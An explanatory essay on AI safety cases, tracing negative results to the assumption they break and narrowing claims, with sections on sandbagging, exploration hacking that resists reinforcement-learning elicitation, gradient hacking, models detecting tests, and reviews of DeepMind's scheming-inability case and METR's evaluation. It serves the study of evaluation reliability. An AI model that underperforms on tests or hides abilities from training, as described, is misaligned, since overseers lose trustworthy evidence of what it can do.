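# Tracing a negative result to the assumption it breaks, and narrowing AI safety claims to match

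## What does it mean to trace a negative result to one assumption?

Every kind of evidence that an AI system is safe depends on assumptions. For example, concluding that a model cannot hack because it scored badly on a hacking test assumes that it was trying to do well. Researchers sometimes discover that such an assumption is false, at least for some systems in some conditions, and developers then have to decide what to do with the safety claims that relied on it. One option is to identify the assumption that failed, keep whatever did not depend on it, and narrow the claim to what the remaining assumptions support. Mathematicians have long done something similar with theorems, and safety engineers with the written arguments they call safety cases.

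### Safety cases and the evidence in them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Before they spread, manufacturers in dangerous industries typically showed that their designs followed a list of rules. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), critics objected after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s that following rules did not push anyone to think through everything that could go wrong. Under a safety case, the system is instead considered unsafe until the developer gives a convincing argument that it is safe. The developer must also state the scope of the argument, meaning the conditions under which it holds,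 and Buhl and colleagues include the assumptions in that scope.

Interest in safety cases for AI grew sharply in 2024. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a research programme on them that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object that AI safety cases mostly examine a finished system just before release. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, rely on decisions they made throughout the design as well as on flight tests. If this criticism is right, AI developers depend more than most on whatever makes a late test informative.

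Three kinds of evidence come up most often in what follows:

- Capability tests measure what a model can do when it tries, such as whether it can break into a simulated computer network.
- Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives a user when it has the chance.
- Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts, may let an observer spot a bad plan before the model carries it out.

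*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments developers can build from this material into four types. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server. In a control argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause one given the safeguards around it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer concedes that the system could cause a catastrophe but claims that it won't, because it reliably behaves as intended. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgment of AI advisors that are at least as credible as human decision-makers. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the types in that order as systems become more capable.

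### Assumptions and defeaters

An enabling assumption is a statement that must be true for evidence to support the claim someone draws from it. Safety engineers have a notation for these assumptions, and some call them side claims. A negative result is a finding that a kind of safety evidence fails in at least some conditions.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, or to doubt that the evidence supports it. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, though the claim may still be true.

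The philosopher John Pollock drew this distinction and illustrates it with swans in *Defeasible Reasoning*. Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that not all swans are white, which rebuts the belief that they all are. Then Simon, a reliable friend, warns that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's warning removes the reason for believing Herbert, but it gives no reason to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident. Similarly, a negative result about a kind of safety evidence removes a reason for believing that a system is safe, but it need not show that any system is dangerous.

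Localizing a negative result means identifying which enabling assumption it shows to be false. Rescoping a safety claim means restating it to cover only what the remaining assumptions support. The restated claim is usually conditional, in the form "the system is safe in this respect if these named assumptions hold".

### The method on an invented example

Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a new model and worries that a customer could use it to break into company networks. The developer builds forty simulated networks, gives the model standard hacking tools and tells it to break into each one. It breaks into none of them. The developer writes in its safety case, "This model cannot break into a defended company network."

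Some months later, outside researchers publish an experiment on several models of the same general kind. They give each model the same hacking tasks twice, with the same tools. The second time, they add a notice that any model with a high score will face restrictions. Several models then fail tasks they had solved the first time.

Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging, and this part of the story is mostly real. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), a paper on detecting sandbagging, cites work in which researchers instructed leading models to underperform selectively, and other work in which models did so as part of schemes nobody had asked for. It also points out that such models would lead regulators to underestimate what AI can do.

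**List the assumptions.** The developer's conclusion needed at least five things to be true:

- The simulated networks were enough like real ones that a model able to break into real networks would have got into some of them.
- The testers' tools and prompts were about as good as anything a determined customer would come up with.
- The model was trying to succeed.
- The scoring program recorded successes as successes.
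- The model on sale is the model that the developer tested.

Clymer and colleagues give a similar list for inability arguments in general, including the premise that fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, reliably brings out whatever ability the model has. *Safety cases at AISI* (2024) makes the broader point that a failed search for danger is evidence of safety only if there is a positive argument that the search was good, for example that the people attacking the system were skilled and had a reason to succeed. This is harder to argue for a capability test, because the model suspected of being dangerous does part of the searching.

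**To find the assumption that the result falsifies**, the developer can go down the list and ask whether the researchers' finding gives any reason to doubt each item. The finding bears on whether the model was trying, but not on how realistic the networks were, how good the tools were, whether the scoring worked or which model is on sale.

The researchers falsified the general assumption that models of this kind do their best on tests like this one, but they did not show that this particular model failed on purpose. The developer had been relying on the general assumption, probably without noticing, as its only reason to believe that its own model had tried. The model may still have tried, but nothing now supports that belief.

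The restated claim rests on the four surviving assumptions and the forty failures. Together, they support the conclusion that either the model cannot break into a defended company network, or it can and it hid the ability. This is logically equivalent to saying that if the model was trying during the tests, it cannot break into a defended company network.

| | In the example |
|---|---|
| Old claim | The model cannot break into a defended company network. |
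| What broke | The assumption that a model of this kind tries its best on such a test. |
| New claim | If the model was trying during the tests, it cannot break into a defended company network. |

A little arithmetic shows how contained the damage is. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for stricter safety cases, recommend judging evidence by how well it discriminates between a claim and its negation. One measure that they discuss, with *c* for the claim and *e* for the evidence, is

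[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

The measure is close to 1 for strong evidence and close to 0 for evidence that fits the claim and its negation about equally well. Say that a model without the ability would fail all forty tasks with probability 0.95, and that a model with the ability, if it tried, would do so with probability 0.05. The measure comes to 0.90. Now suppose that half of all capable models would sandbag on such a test, and would then certainly fail it. The probability that a capable model fails everything rises from 0.05 to 0.525, and the measure falls to about 0.29. The other probability, that of failure in a model without the ability, has not moved at all. And if the developer could somehow establish that the model had tried, the measure would go straight back to 0.90. (The numbers are made up. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves mostly advise against putting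 figures on such judgements and prefer rough grades like low and high.)

A high score on a capability test is still good evidence of danger, even though the result makes a low score weaker evidence of safety. If the model had broken into thirty of the forty networks, sandbagging would be no reason to doubt its skill, because a model can fail on purpose but can't fake success without some form of cheating.

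The new claim is not enough to justify selling the model, since nobody knows whether its condition holds. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to AI, recommends that a safety team facing a defeater gather evidence to settle whether it is true. If the team refutes the defeater, the original argument stands. If the evidence sustains it, the team must change the argument or the system, though the paper also allows the team to knowingly accept some doubts. Here the developer might try to refute the defeater by fine-tuning the model on examples of successful break-ins, to see whether training brings out what prompting did not. Or it might give up on inability and argue from control. But a control argument, as Clymer and colleagues define it, still includes a claim that the model is unable to get round the safeguards. If the developer's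 evidence for that claim is a test in which the same model tried and failed to get round them, the control argument relies on the same doubtful assumption as the original one.

A real safety case ran into a similar problem. Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, largely because it had done poorly on tests of stealth and situational awareness. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* and noted, among much else, that the company had not ruled out sandbagging. They judged that the stealth tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model does not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks the company designed. They found weak support for the broader claim that it lacks such stealth where it would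 matter in use. Sandbagging was only one of their reasons, so this is not a clean case of tracing a failure to a single assumption. But here too the evidence better supports a narrower claim, and one improvement the reviewers suggest is to word the claim more tightly.

Barrett and colleagues also dispute a separate premise, Google DeepMind's argument that a misaligned model would need great stealth to do severe harm. They point to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines although nobody was hiding anything. Better testing would not answer this objection.

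### Two simpler responses

The developer in the example could have reacted more simply. It could have concluded that capability tests are worthless and stopped using them, or dismissed the experiment as a special case on the grounds that those models had read a notice about restrictions and its own hadn't.

Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, names both reactions. In his imaginary classroom, pupils discuss a theorem about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The theorem is that the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, always equals 2. The teacher's three-step proof begins with the claim that the surface of any polyhedron can be stretched flat once one face is cut out. A pupil then produces a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it, which has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, giving 4. One classmate wants to scrap the theorem and start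 afresh, which Lakatos calls the method of surrender. Another insists that the hollow cube is a monster, not a polyhedron, which Lakatos calls monster-barring.

The teacher does neither. He values a proof because it breaks one conjecture into several smaller ones, which gives criticism more targets. The hollow cube is a counterexample to the first step, because nobody can stretch its surface flat after removing a face. The natural repair is to make that step a condition and claim the formula only for polyhedra that can be stretched flat this way. Lakatos calls this lemma-incorporation, a lemma being a subsidiary step in a proof. The developer does something close to this when it writes "if the model was trying" into its safety claim.

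Surrender means discarding the high scores, which were never in doubt, and the low scores of any model whose effort the developer can establish by other means. Dismissal may be correct. Perhaps only an explicit notice makes models hold back, and the developer's test contained no such notice. But dismissal adds a new assumption, that nothing in the test gave the model a similar reason to fail. The developer needs some evidence for that assumption, and calling the experiment unrepresentative doesn't provide any.

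### The main difficulty

The example was easy because the researchers kept the models, tasks and tools fixed and changed only the notice, so when the scores fell there was only one assumption to blame. Often, a negative result could be due to any of several assumptions.

Suppose that the experiment had never taken place, and that a month after release a customer used the model to break into a well-defended company's network. The break-in would show that the developer's claim was false, but not why the tests missed it. The model may have been holding back during the tests. The simulated networks may have been harder than the real one, or the customer may have written better tools than the testers had. A bug may have recorded successes as failures, or the developer may have updated the model after testing it. Each of these explanations fits the known facts (forty recorded failures and one real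 break-in), and so does any combination of them, so there are thirty-one ways for at least one of the five assumptions to be false.

A negative result contradicts the assumptions as a set. Pollock observes that giving up the conclusion of a deductively valid argument requires giving up at least one of its premises, but logic alone does not determine which one.

If a developer blames the wrong assumption, the narrower claim can also be false. Suppose the developer blames sandbagging and narrows the claim to "if the model was trying during the tests, it cannot break into a defended company network", when the real problem was the simulated networks. The model was trying, and it can break in, so the new claim is false too. The method therefore depends on being able to tell which assumption failed.

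## How is a type of safety evidence broken down into its assumptions?

The developer in the invented example had a list of five assumptions to check. A real developer has to write its own list, and some assumptions are hard to notice. Safety engineers find them by writing out the argument in small steps and asking what would have to be true for each step to hold.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

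A common notation for this is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). A claim is a statement about the world that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot find security flaws in software". Evidence is a record of an observation, such as a test report. An argument is a single step from evidence to a claim, or from several narrow claims to a broader one. The case forms a tree, with the broadest claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

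Bloomfield and Rushby allow only five kinds of step, so that authors have less room to improvise. The two simpler ones are calculation, which works out one quantity from others, and concretion, which replaces a vague term with a precise one, as when a company defines "unacceptable harm" to include any loss above $10 million. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* illustrates the other three (decomposition, evidence incorporation and substitution) with a made-up argument about how quickly a developer could shut down a model once people began using it for a new type of cyberattack.

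In a decomposition, the author splits a claim into parts. For example, the claim that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days becomes three claims about how long it takes to detect the attack, revise the safety case and switch the model off. The total could still exceed seven days if somebody waits over a weekend between activities, so the author adds a side-claim, or warrant, that the three activities follow one another without delay. The side-claim gives this enabling assumption its own place in the diagram.

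In evidence incorporation, an observation directly supports a claim. For example, a successful test of the developer's emergency procedure supports the claim that the developer will switch the model off within a day. The side-claim is that the test resembled a real emergency. Here the paper attaches the defeater that the developer might not follow the procedure under pressure.

In a substitution, the author replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing that is easier to check. For example, nobody can measure the damage from attacks that haven't happened, but the author can look up past attacks and find (in the made-up argument) that no new type of attack ever caused more than $1 billion of damage within seven days of its detection. The side-claim is that attacks using AI will be like the earlier ones in this respect.

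In such a diagram, rebutting defeaters attach to the claims. Undercutting defeaters attach to the steps and usually contradict the steps' side-claims. The paper adds a third kind, the undermining defeater, which is a reason to doubt the evidence itself, for example that it was recorded badly.

### Why every gap should become a sentence

Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, which means that the narrow claims and the side-claim together guarantee the broad one:

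(S₁ and S₂ and … and Sₙ and W) implies C,

where C is the broad claim, S₁ to Sₙ are the narrow ones and W is the side-claim. Many authors of safety cases settle for less and write steps in which the narrow claims merely make the broad one likely. A reviewer who distrusts such a step can't say much more than that it looks weak. Once the author has written down W, the reviewer can ask whether W is true and what evidence supports it.

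An author can always make a step deductive by letting W be "if the narrow claims are true, then so is the broad one", but that W is useless. Bloomfield and Rushby accept something similar as a stopgap in an unfinished case, where the author may add a side-claim that reads "something missing here", with no evidence under it, as a reminder. The hard part is replacing the placeholder with a statement specific enough to test.

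Writing out the assumptions also shows how much their combined uncertainty lowers confidence in the top claim. If the claims at the bottom of the tree are independent, confidence in the top claim is the product of confidence in each. *Assessing confidence* worked through a fragment with seven components and found that 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95). At 90% each, confidence in the conclusion falls to 48%. A full safety case has far more than seven components. Leaving an assumption out of the diagram raises the calculated confidence without reducing the actual doubt.

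### A hacking test taken apart

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, used CAE to write out the argument that a model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous. This is the argument that the developer in the invented example was making without spelling it out. It runs downwards from the claim that releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk:

1. The developer divides attacks into conventional ones and new kinds that AI might make possible. It can't test for new kinds in advance, so it undertakes to watch for them after release and to withdraw the model if necessary.
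2. It divides conventional attacks into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one scenario, the model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer can concentrate on the easiest scenarios, on the grounds that a model that is no help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
3. It substitutes test tasks for the scenario. The tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player uses hacking skills to find a string of text hidden in a computer system. The model passes as safe if it cannot raise a non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
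4. It chooses how to run the tests, for example with the model working alone or with human volunteers using it.
5. It reports the scores and argues that they reflect the model's full ability. A score could be too low because the testers did not try hard enough to bring the ability out, or because the model was sandbagging.

The second step implicitly assumes that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for models.

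Goemans and colleagues name eight defeaters. *Assessing confidence* then tried to estimate how likely each was to be valid by asking fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to play different experts and revise their answers over several rounds.

| What the developer assumes | Reason for doubt | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| It will catch new kinds of attack in time. | Harm may come faster than anyone can notice and respond. | 71% |
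| It will withdraw the model if it has to. | It has strong incentives not to. | 67% |
| Its scenarios cover the serious attacks. | Some methods of attack are secret for reasons of national security. | 69% |
| Its tasks are a fair selection. | Testers under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model does badly on. | 66% |
| Total scores reflect real ability. | Skills may combine in ways that the totals miss. | 68% |
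| Its testers know the best techniques. | People who find better ones may keep them private. | 62% |
| Its training examples are good enough. | Some attackers, especially states, may have better ones. | 73% |
| A model cannot keep an ability hidden through fine-tuning. | A scheming model might manage it. | 19% |

The percentages deserve little weight because the fifty simulated experts were all copies of one weak model. The first two columns are more useful. Most of the assumptions are about people (testers, executives, attackers and governments). Only the last is about something the model might do on purpose. The simulated experts thought it by far the least likely to cause problems, and Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the models of the day were very unlikely to be capable of such deception. Researchers have since tested that assumption several times.

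### Is the model trying its best?

What a tester has to assume about the model's effort depends on the kind of test.

- If the tester only prompts the model, the tester assumes that the model is not gaming the test, which is the assumption that failed in the invented example.
- The tester can first train the model on the task by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever scored well. This assumes that the model makes some good attempts for the training to strengthen.
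- The tester can instead use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked examples. This removes the need for good attempts, but assumes that the model can't interfere with the learning itself, which researchers call gradient hacking.

Both kinds of training are useful mainly for testing what a model can do. If a tester trains a model to deceive people and it does, the tester learns that the model can deceive people, but not whether it would have done so without the training.

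By 2024, researchers had good reason to doubt the assumption behind plain prompting. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) cites studies of sandbagging and work on "password-locked" models, which imitated a weaker model unless the prompt contained a particular trigger. Models can also often detect when they are being tested, so a model could in principle hold back only during tests.

Training seemed to be a good way to recover abilities that a model hides. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in the password-locked models, and a 2025 comparison found that fine-tuning methods generally worked best. Goemans and colleagues had also proposed fine-tuning as the main safeguard against sandbagging. Developers now use reinforcement learning to bring out dangerous abilities before they release a model.

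But reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model does during training. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt's reward is compared with the group's average. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, and the model has nothing to learn from. A model that could solve the task but never does during training would look just like a model that can't. When a model deliberately alters what it tries in order to influence the result of its training, Jang and colleagues call it exploration hacking.

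To find out whether this is possible, researchers trained reasoning models to follow a strategy of underperforming on certain biosecurity or AI research tasks. They then used reinforcement learning to try to recover the ability. The models resisted, while still doing well on related tasks. Unlike the older password-locked models, which had only imitated a weaker model, these carried out a deliberate plan.

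This shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always bring out what a model can do. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary models, because the researchers had built theirs to resist. Some leading models that nobody had trained to resist would still reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration if they knew enough about their training. They did this more often when they picked up the information from their surroundings than when the researchers stated it in the instructions. Jang and colleagues concluded that these models could reason about such a strategy but showed little tendency to act on it.

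Supervised fine-tuning on harmless worked examples did better, quickly restoring the missing ability in the resistant models. Monitors could also detect the resistance, whether they read the models' reasoning or only their actions. A method that adds random noise to a model's parameters could detect it too.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, examines the assumptions that supervised fine-tuning itself relies on. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger had named gradient hacking as the main way it could fail, but Redwood Research is more worried about mundane failures.

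One problem is that the training examples may not be good enough. People who write them must be able to do the task about as well as the model could, using methods that suit the model. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. Training such an agent to copy the experts might make it perform worse.

Another is that the model may hold back only where the training doesn't reach. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. The model holds back on only one task, colluding with another AI system, which is in the test set. Training doesn't correct this because the model never holds back during training. The model might also notice that it did not write the worked examples, follow them during training, and go back to underperforming when it writes its own answers.

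A developer who doubts the human examples can return to reinforcement learning, which may find methods that no human would demonstrate but again relies on the model to explore. The developer could also combine the two, starting with weak examples and using reinforcement learning to improve on them. This assumes the model can't tell which tasks people can demonstrate, since otherwise it could hold back on only the tasks they can't.

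Another argument against sandbagging doesn't require training the model on the task. If a model's score matches the trend from earlier models, sandbagging is less likely, because it would be hard for a model to underperform by exactly the right amount. This assumes that the trend is predictable, and Redwood Research concedes that for many abilities it may not be. Its post also argues, more simply, that sandbagging was not a worry because models at the time could barely reason about it. Developers can no longer rely on that, given the reasoning that Jang and colleagues observed.

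So every repair brings an assumption of its own, but repairs can still help. A model can hide an ability from a prompted test just by giving wrong answers. To hide it through supervised fine-tuning, the model has to keep failing after being shown how to succeed and trained to do so. Assuming that a model won't do this is much safer than assuming that it won't deliberately fail a prompted test, though neither assumption is certain.

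### When the evidence is somebody's word

An outside evaluator also faces the problem of not knowing how the developer trained the model. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, dealt with this partly by asking OpenAI when it evaluated the company's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR wanted to know whether another six months of similar development could lead to either of two dangers. One was AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or otherwise sets off a rapid escalation in AI capabilities. The other was AI that can acquire resources, keep itself running and avoid shutdown without human help.

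METR started from the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It estimated this at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then extrapolated past growth on pessimistic settings and got a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed that most reasonable projections of this kind would stay below 20 hours, and it judged that either danger would require a time horizon longer than that.

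The conclusion that the risk was low also depended on five assumptions that METR could not settle by testing the model. METR published them together with what OpenAI had told it about each.

| What METR assumed | What OpenAI asserted |
|---|---|
| The model's training gave it no incentive to hide relevant information or otherwise make METR's results misleading. | Nobody artificially suppressed relevant capabilities. No direct training pressure pushed the model to hide or obscure misaligned reasoning in its reasoning traces. |
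| There was no reason to expect a large jump in the model's ability to sandbag or to tamper with tests. | The capabilities that METR measured fit the trend, given the increase in effective training compute. There is no particular reason to think GPT-5's reasoning traces less monitorable than METR would assume. |
| METR's results agree with what OpenAI's own researchers know. | OpenAI knows of no evidence that directly contradicts the core results. It has shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. |
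| The model has no unexpectedly easy opportunity to sabotage evidence gathering, safety or security at OpenAI. | OpenAI does not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work. The model does not access or perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. |
| The assumptions behind the 20-hour limit are reasonable. | OpenAI shared confidential information about them. |

METR also relied on assertions from OpenAI in its earlier evaluation of GPT-5. It says it did not independently verify the assurances in the table and took them as true for the assessment. It also discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post.

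The table shows where the argument could fail. Readers without OpenAI's confidential information can't check the fifth row. In the second row, the assurance about reasoning traces names GPT-5, not the model METR was testing. The first row requires OpenAI to know what happened in its own training runs, and a developer can be honestly mistaken about that. For example, OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought.

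METR could measure how much some of its other assumptions mattered. It had counted successes that the model got by cheating as failures, and counting them as successes would have raised the time horizon to 3 hours 50 minutes. Leaving out seven faulty tasks would have raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. Neither change would have affected the conclusion. METR could not make such a calculation for the assurances. If OpenAI had suppressed the model's abilities, the true time horizon could have been almost anything above the measured one. METR looked for signs of sandbagging in the model's reasoning and found none, but it called this evidence weak. It could justify treating that reasoning as honest only if the first two assurances were true.

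### Can a list of assumptions be complete?

Every decomposition needs a side-claim that the parts cover the whole. Goemans and colleagues make several such claims, at least one of which is certainly true. Conventional and new attacks together cover all attacks, because a new attack is by definition one that isn't conventional. But this means the second category includes attacks nobody has thought of, and nobody can design a test for those.

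Two other claims of completeness in the template are less secure, and Goemans and colleagues assume both without evidence. One is that the developer has considered every relevant aspect of the test tasks. The other is that poor testing and sandbagging are the only important reasons a score might be too low.

The second of these is doubtful. Redwood Research mentions two other reasons. A model may remain averse to harmful tasks despite its developer's attempts to make it purely helpful, or it may imitate what a human would say instead of working out the best answer. The model isn't being strategic in either case, and the testers needn't have been careless. Stretching "poor testing" to cover both would make it another catch-all. Goemans and colleagues themselves suggest that uncertainty about completeness is perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases.

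An August 2026 audit shows how much a published safety case can leave unstated. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) re-examined Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* had already found faults in that safety case, including missing side-claims. Barrett and colleagues asked whether a hypothetical robot manufacturer could reuse Google DeepMind's argument if it wanted Gemini to write software for robots that work alongside people.

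They rewrote the argument so that its substitutions and side-claims were explicit, then looked for statements that were not literally true but might be "true enough". The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls these felicitous falsehoods. A physicist who ignores friction to make a problem clearer is using one. The researchers distinguished them from useful assumptions, which people accept for the sake of reasoning whether or not they turn out to be true. A statement that was neither became a defeater. They tested four candidates:

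- An AI system's ability to act stealthily is equivalent to a human's.
- Oversight works as well on AI systems as it does on human employees.
- Situational awareness consists of exactly three things: knowing facts about language models and how people train and oversee them, using those facts to pursue a goal, and seeking new information about the current situation.
- A model without stealth and situational awareness has no ability to cause unacceptable harm.

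None of the four assumptions was true enough. The researchers replaced the one about oversight with specific claims about how the manufacturer would check the code, and the other three became defeaters. The imaginary manufacturer had a stricter standard than Google DeepMind, counting a single death or a loss of more than $10 million as unacceptable. An assumption that wasn't true enough for the manufacturer might therefore have been true enough for Google DeepMind. But the researchers mainly objected that the three assumptions lacked evidence, which is a problem for Google DeepMind too.

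Moving the argument to a different company exposed another assumption, which is easy to overlook while the model stays at Google. Google DeepMind had presented its case as an inability argument, but the case relied on oversight inside Google, which a customer doesn't get with the model. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest that it was really a control argument.

The researchers' own list was also incomplete. After building the manufacturer's safety case and searching it for defeaters, they compared it with British government guidance on employees who turn against their employer, and found that they had not considered whether the AI might influence human staff to do harm. A developer checking its list after a negative result should therefore allow for the possibility that the failed assumption isn't on it.

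## How can one tell which assumption a result has broken?

When a result contradicts the safety claim, the developer has to decide which assumption is false, and that assumption may not be on the developer's list. Physicists faced the same difficulty long before AI developers did, and philosophers of science have argued about it for more than a century.

### The Duhem problem

Suppose that a hypothesis H and some background assumptions A₁ to Aₙ together imply that researchers will observe O:

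(H and A₁ and … and Aₙ) implies O.

If they don't observe O, all that follows is

not-H or not-A₁ or … or not-Aₙ.

At least one of the statements is false, and it could be any of them. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem early in the twentieth century. In a passage quoted by Mayo (1996) in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, he wrote that a failed prediction shows that there is an error somewhere among the physicist's propositions, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us". A physicist who blames one proposition implicitly trusts all the others.

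Two failed predictions in astronomy had the same logical form, but a different assumption was wrong in each. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that they knew of every planet, which led them to Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they looked for a planet inside its orbit, but there wasn't one. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the orbit. Gershman (2019) cites Neptune to show that blaming a background assumption, or auxiliary hypothesis, can lead to discoveries, although people also do it to protect a favourite theory.

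Duhem was writing about physics and did not extend the problem to logic or mathematics. The American philosopher W. V. Quine did, arguing in 1951 that people test their beliefs against experience "as a corporate body" and could in principle revise any of them, even the laws of logic, to accommodate a surprising observation. AI developers can ignore the possibility of revising logic or mathematics, since nobody will do that in response to a failed safety test. Duhem's narrower version is still a problem for them, because he thought that physicists eventually use good sense to decide which assumption to reject, and good sense is difficult to write into a safety case.

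### Sharing out the blame with probabilities

Assumptions differ in how doubtful they were before the result and in how well their being false would explain it. Bayesian philosophers use probabilities to account for both. Their standard example, which the philosopher Jon Dorling published in 1979, concerns the Moon.

Astronomers had noticed that the Moon seemed to be gradually speeding up in its orbit. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, and they took it as a triumph for the theory. Then John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected calculation no longer matched the observations. Almost all astronomers kept Newton's theory and instead gave up the assumption that tidal friction and similar influences were too small to matter. Tidal friction slows the Earth's rotation, which astronomers used as their clock, so it made the Moon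 look faster. Dorling argued that it was rational to keep the theory and give up the assumption.

Call the theory T and the assumption about friction A. Dorling supposed that a typical astronomer gave T a probability of 0.9 and A a probability of 0.6, and treated them as independent. That leaves four possibilities:

| T | A | Probability beforehand | Probability of the observation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
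| true | true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| true | false | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 |
| false | true | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 |
| false | false | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The products add up to 0.02006. To get the new probability of T, divide the products in the rows where T is true by that total, and do the same for A:

P(T | observation) = 0.018 / 0.02006 ≈ 0.897

P(A | observation) = 0.00006 / 0.02006 ≈ 0.003

So the theory barely suffers, while the assumption about friction, which the astronomer had thought more likely true than false, is almost certainly wrong.

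The figures in the fourth column come from the original paper and from Dorling's *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982). He took 0.05 as the chance that some unknown influence would produce an effect in the right direction and within 10% of the right size. The 0.001 is so low because rival theories couldn't explain the observation either. Most of them, like Newton's, implied no long-term speeding up, and theories in which gravity travels at a finite speed tended to imply far too much. Dorling guessed that about one-fiftieth of astronomers' confidence in rival theories went to those that would give roughly the right effect, and he multiplied this by the same 0.05 to get 0.001.

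These likelihoods account for only part of the result. If the astronomer had learned only that T and A were not both true, the probability of T would have fallen to 0.78 and that of A to 0.13. Michael Strevens proposed in 2001 that philosophers isolate the effect of learning only this. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that his proposal oversimplifies the problem. An actual observation usually carries more information, and in Dorling's example the extra information lowers the probability of A from 0.13 to 0.003.

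### Did Dorling choose the numbers to suit?

Mayo compares Dorling's calculation to a homework problem in which the student already knows the answer and has to find probabilities that produce it. Swapping the numbers for T and A gives the opposite verdict from the same observation. She also thinks 0.9 is a high probability for T, because it leaves only 0.1 for all its rivals combined, including those nobody has thought of. Hartmann (2024), who defends modern Bayesianism, doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed Lakatos either.

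Dorling had a partial reply in his 1982 paper. He reworked the example with other numbers and found that A still took most of the blame:

| T beforehand | A beforehand | T afterwards | A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.897 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.165 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.067 |

In the last row, the astronomer starts out more confident in A than in T, yet A's probability still falls sharply. The 0.05 has no effect, because it multiplies every product in the table and cancels. The verdict depends mainly on the one-fiftieth, Dorling's estimate of the fraction of rivals that could explain the observation. If every rival had predicted it, the astronomer in the last row would have ended up with a probability of 0.13 for T and 0.78 for A.

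This answers the charge that the result needs carefully tuned numbers, but not Mayo's main complaint that the calculation can't show whether its inputs are right. An astronomer who thinks many rivals could explain the Moon's motion will disagree with Dorling, and Bayes's theorem won't settle their dispute, though the calculation does identify what they should be arguing about.

Dorling's favourable conditions often don't hold in AI safety. He contrasts the Moon case with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. Rival theories easily explained why they rose instead, so Marx's theory lost much of its credibility. The customer's break-in from the invented hacking example is similar, since sandbagging, unrealistic networks and a broken scoring program would each explain it. If all the explanations predict the facts equally well, the facts can't change how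 likely they are relative to one another, and the developer is left with the suspicions it started with.

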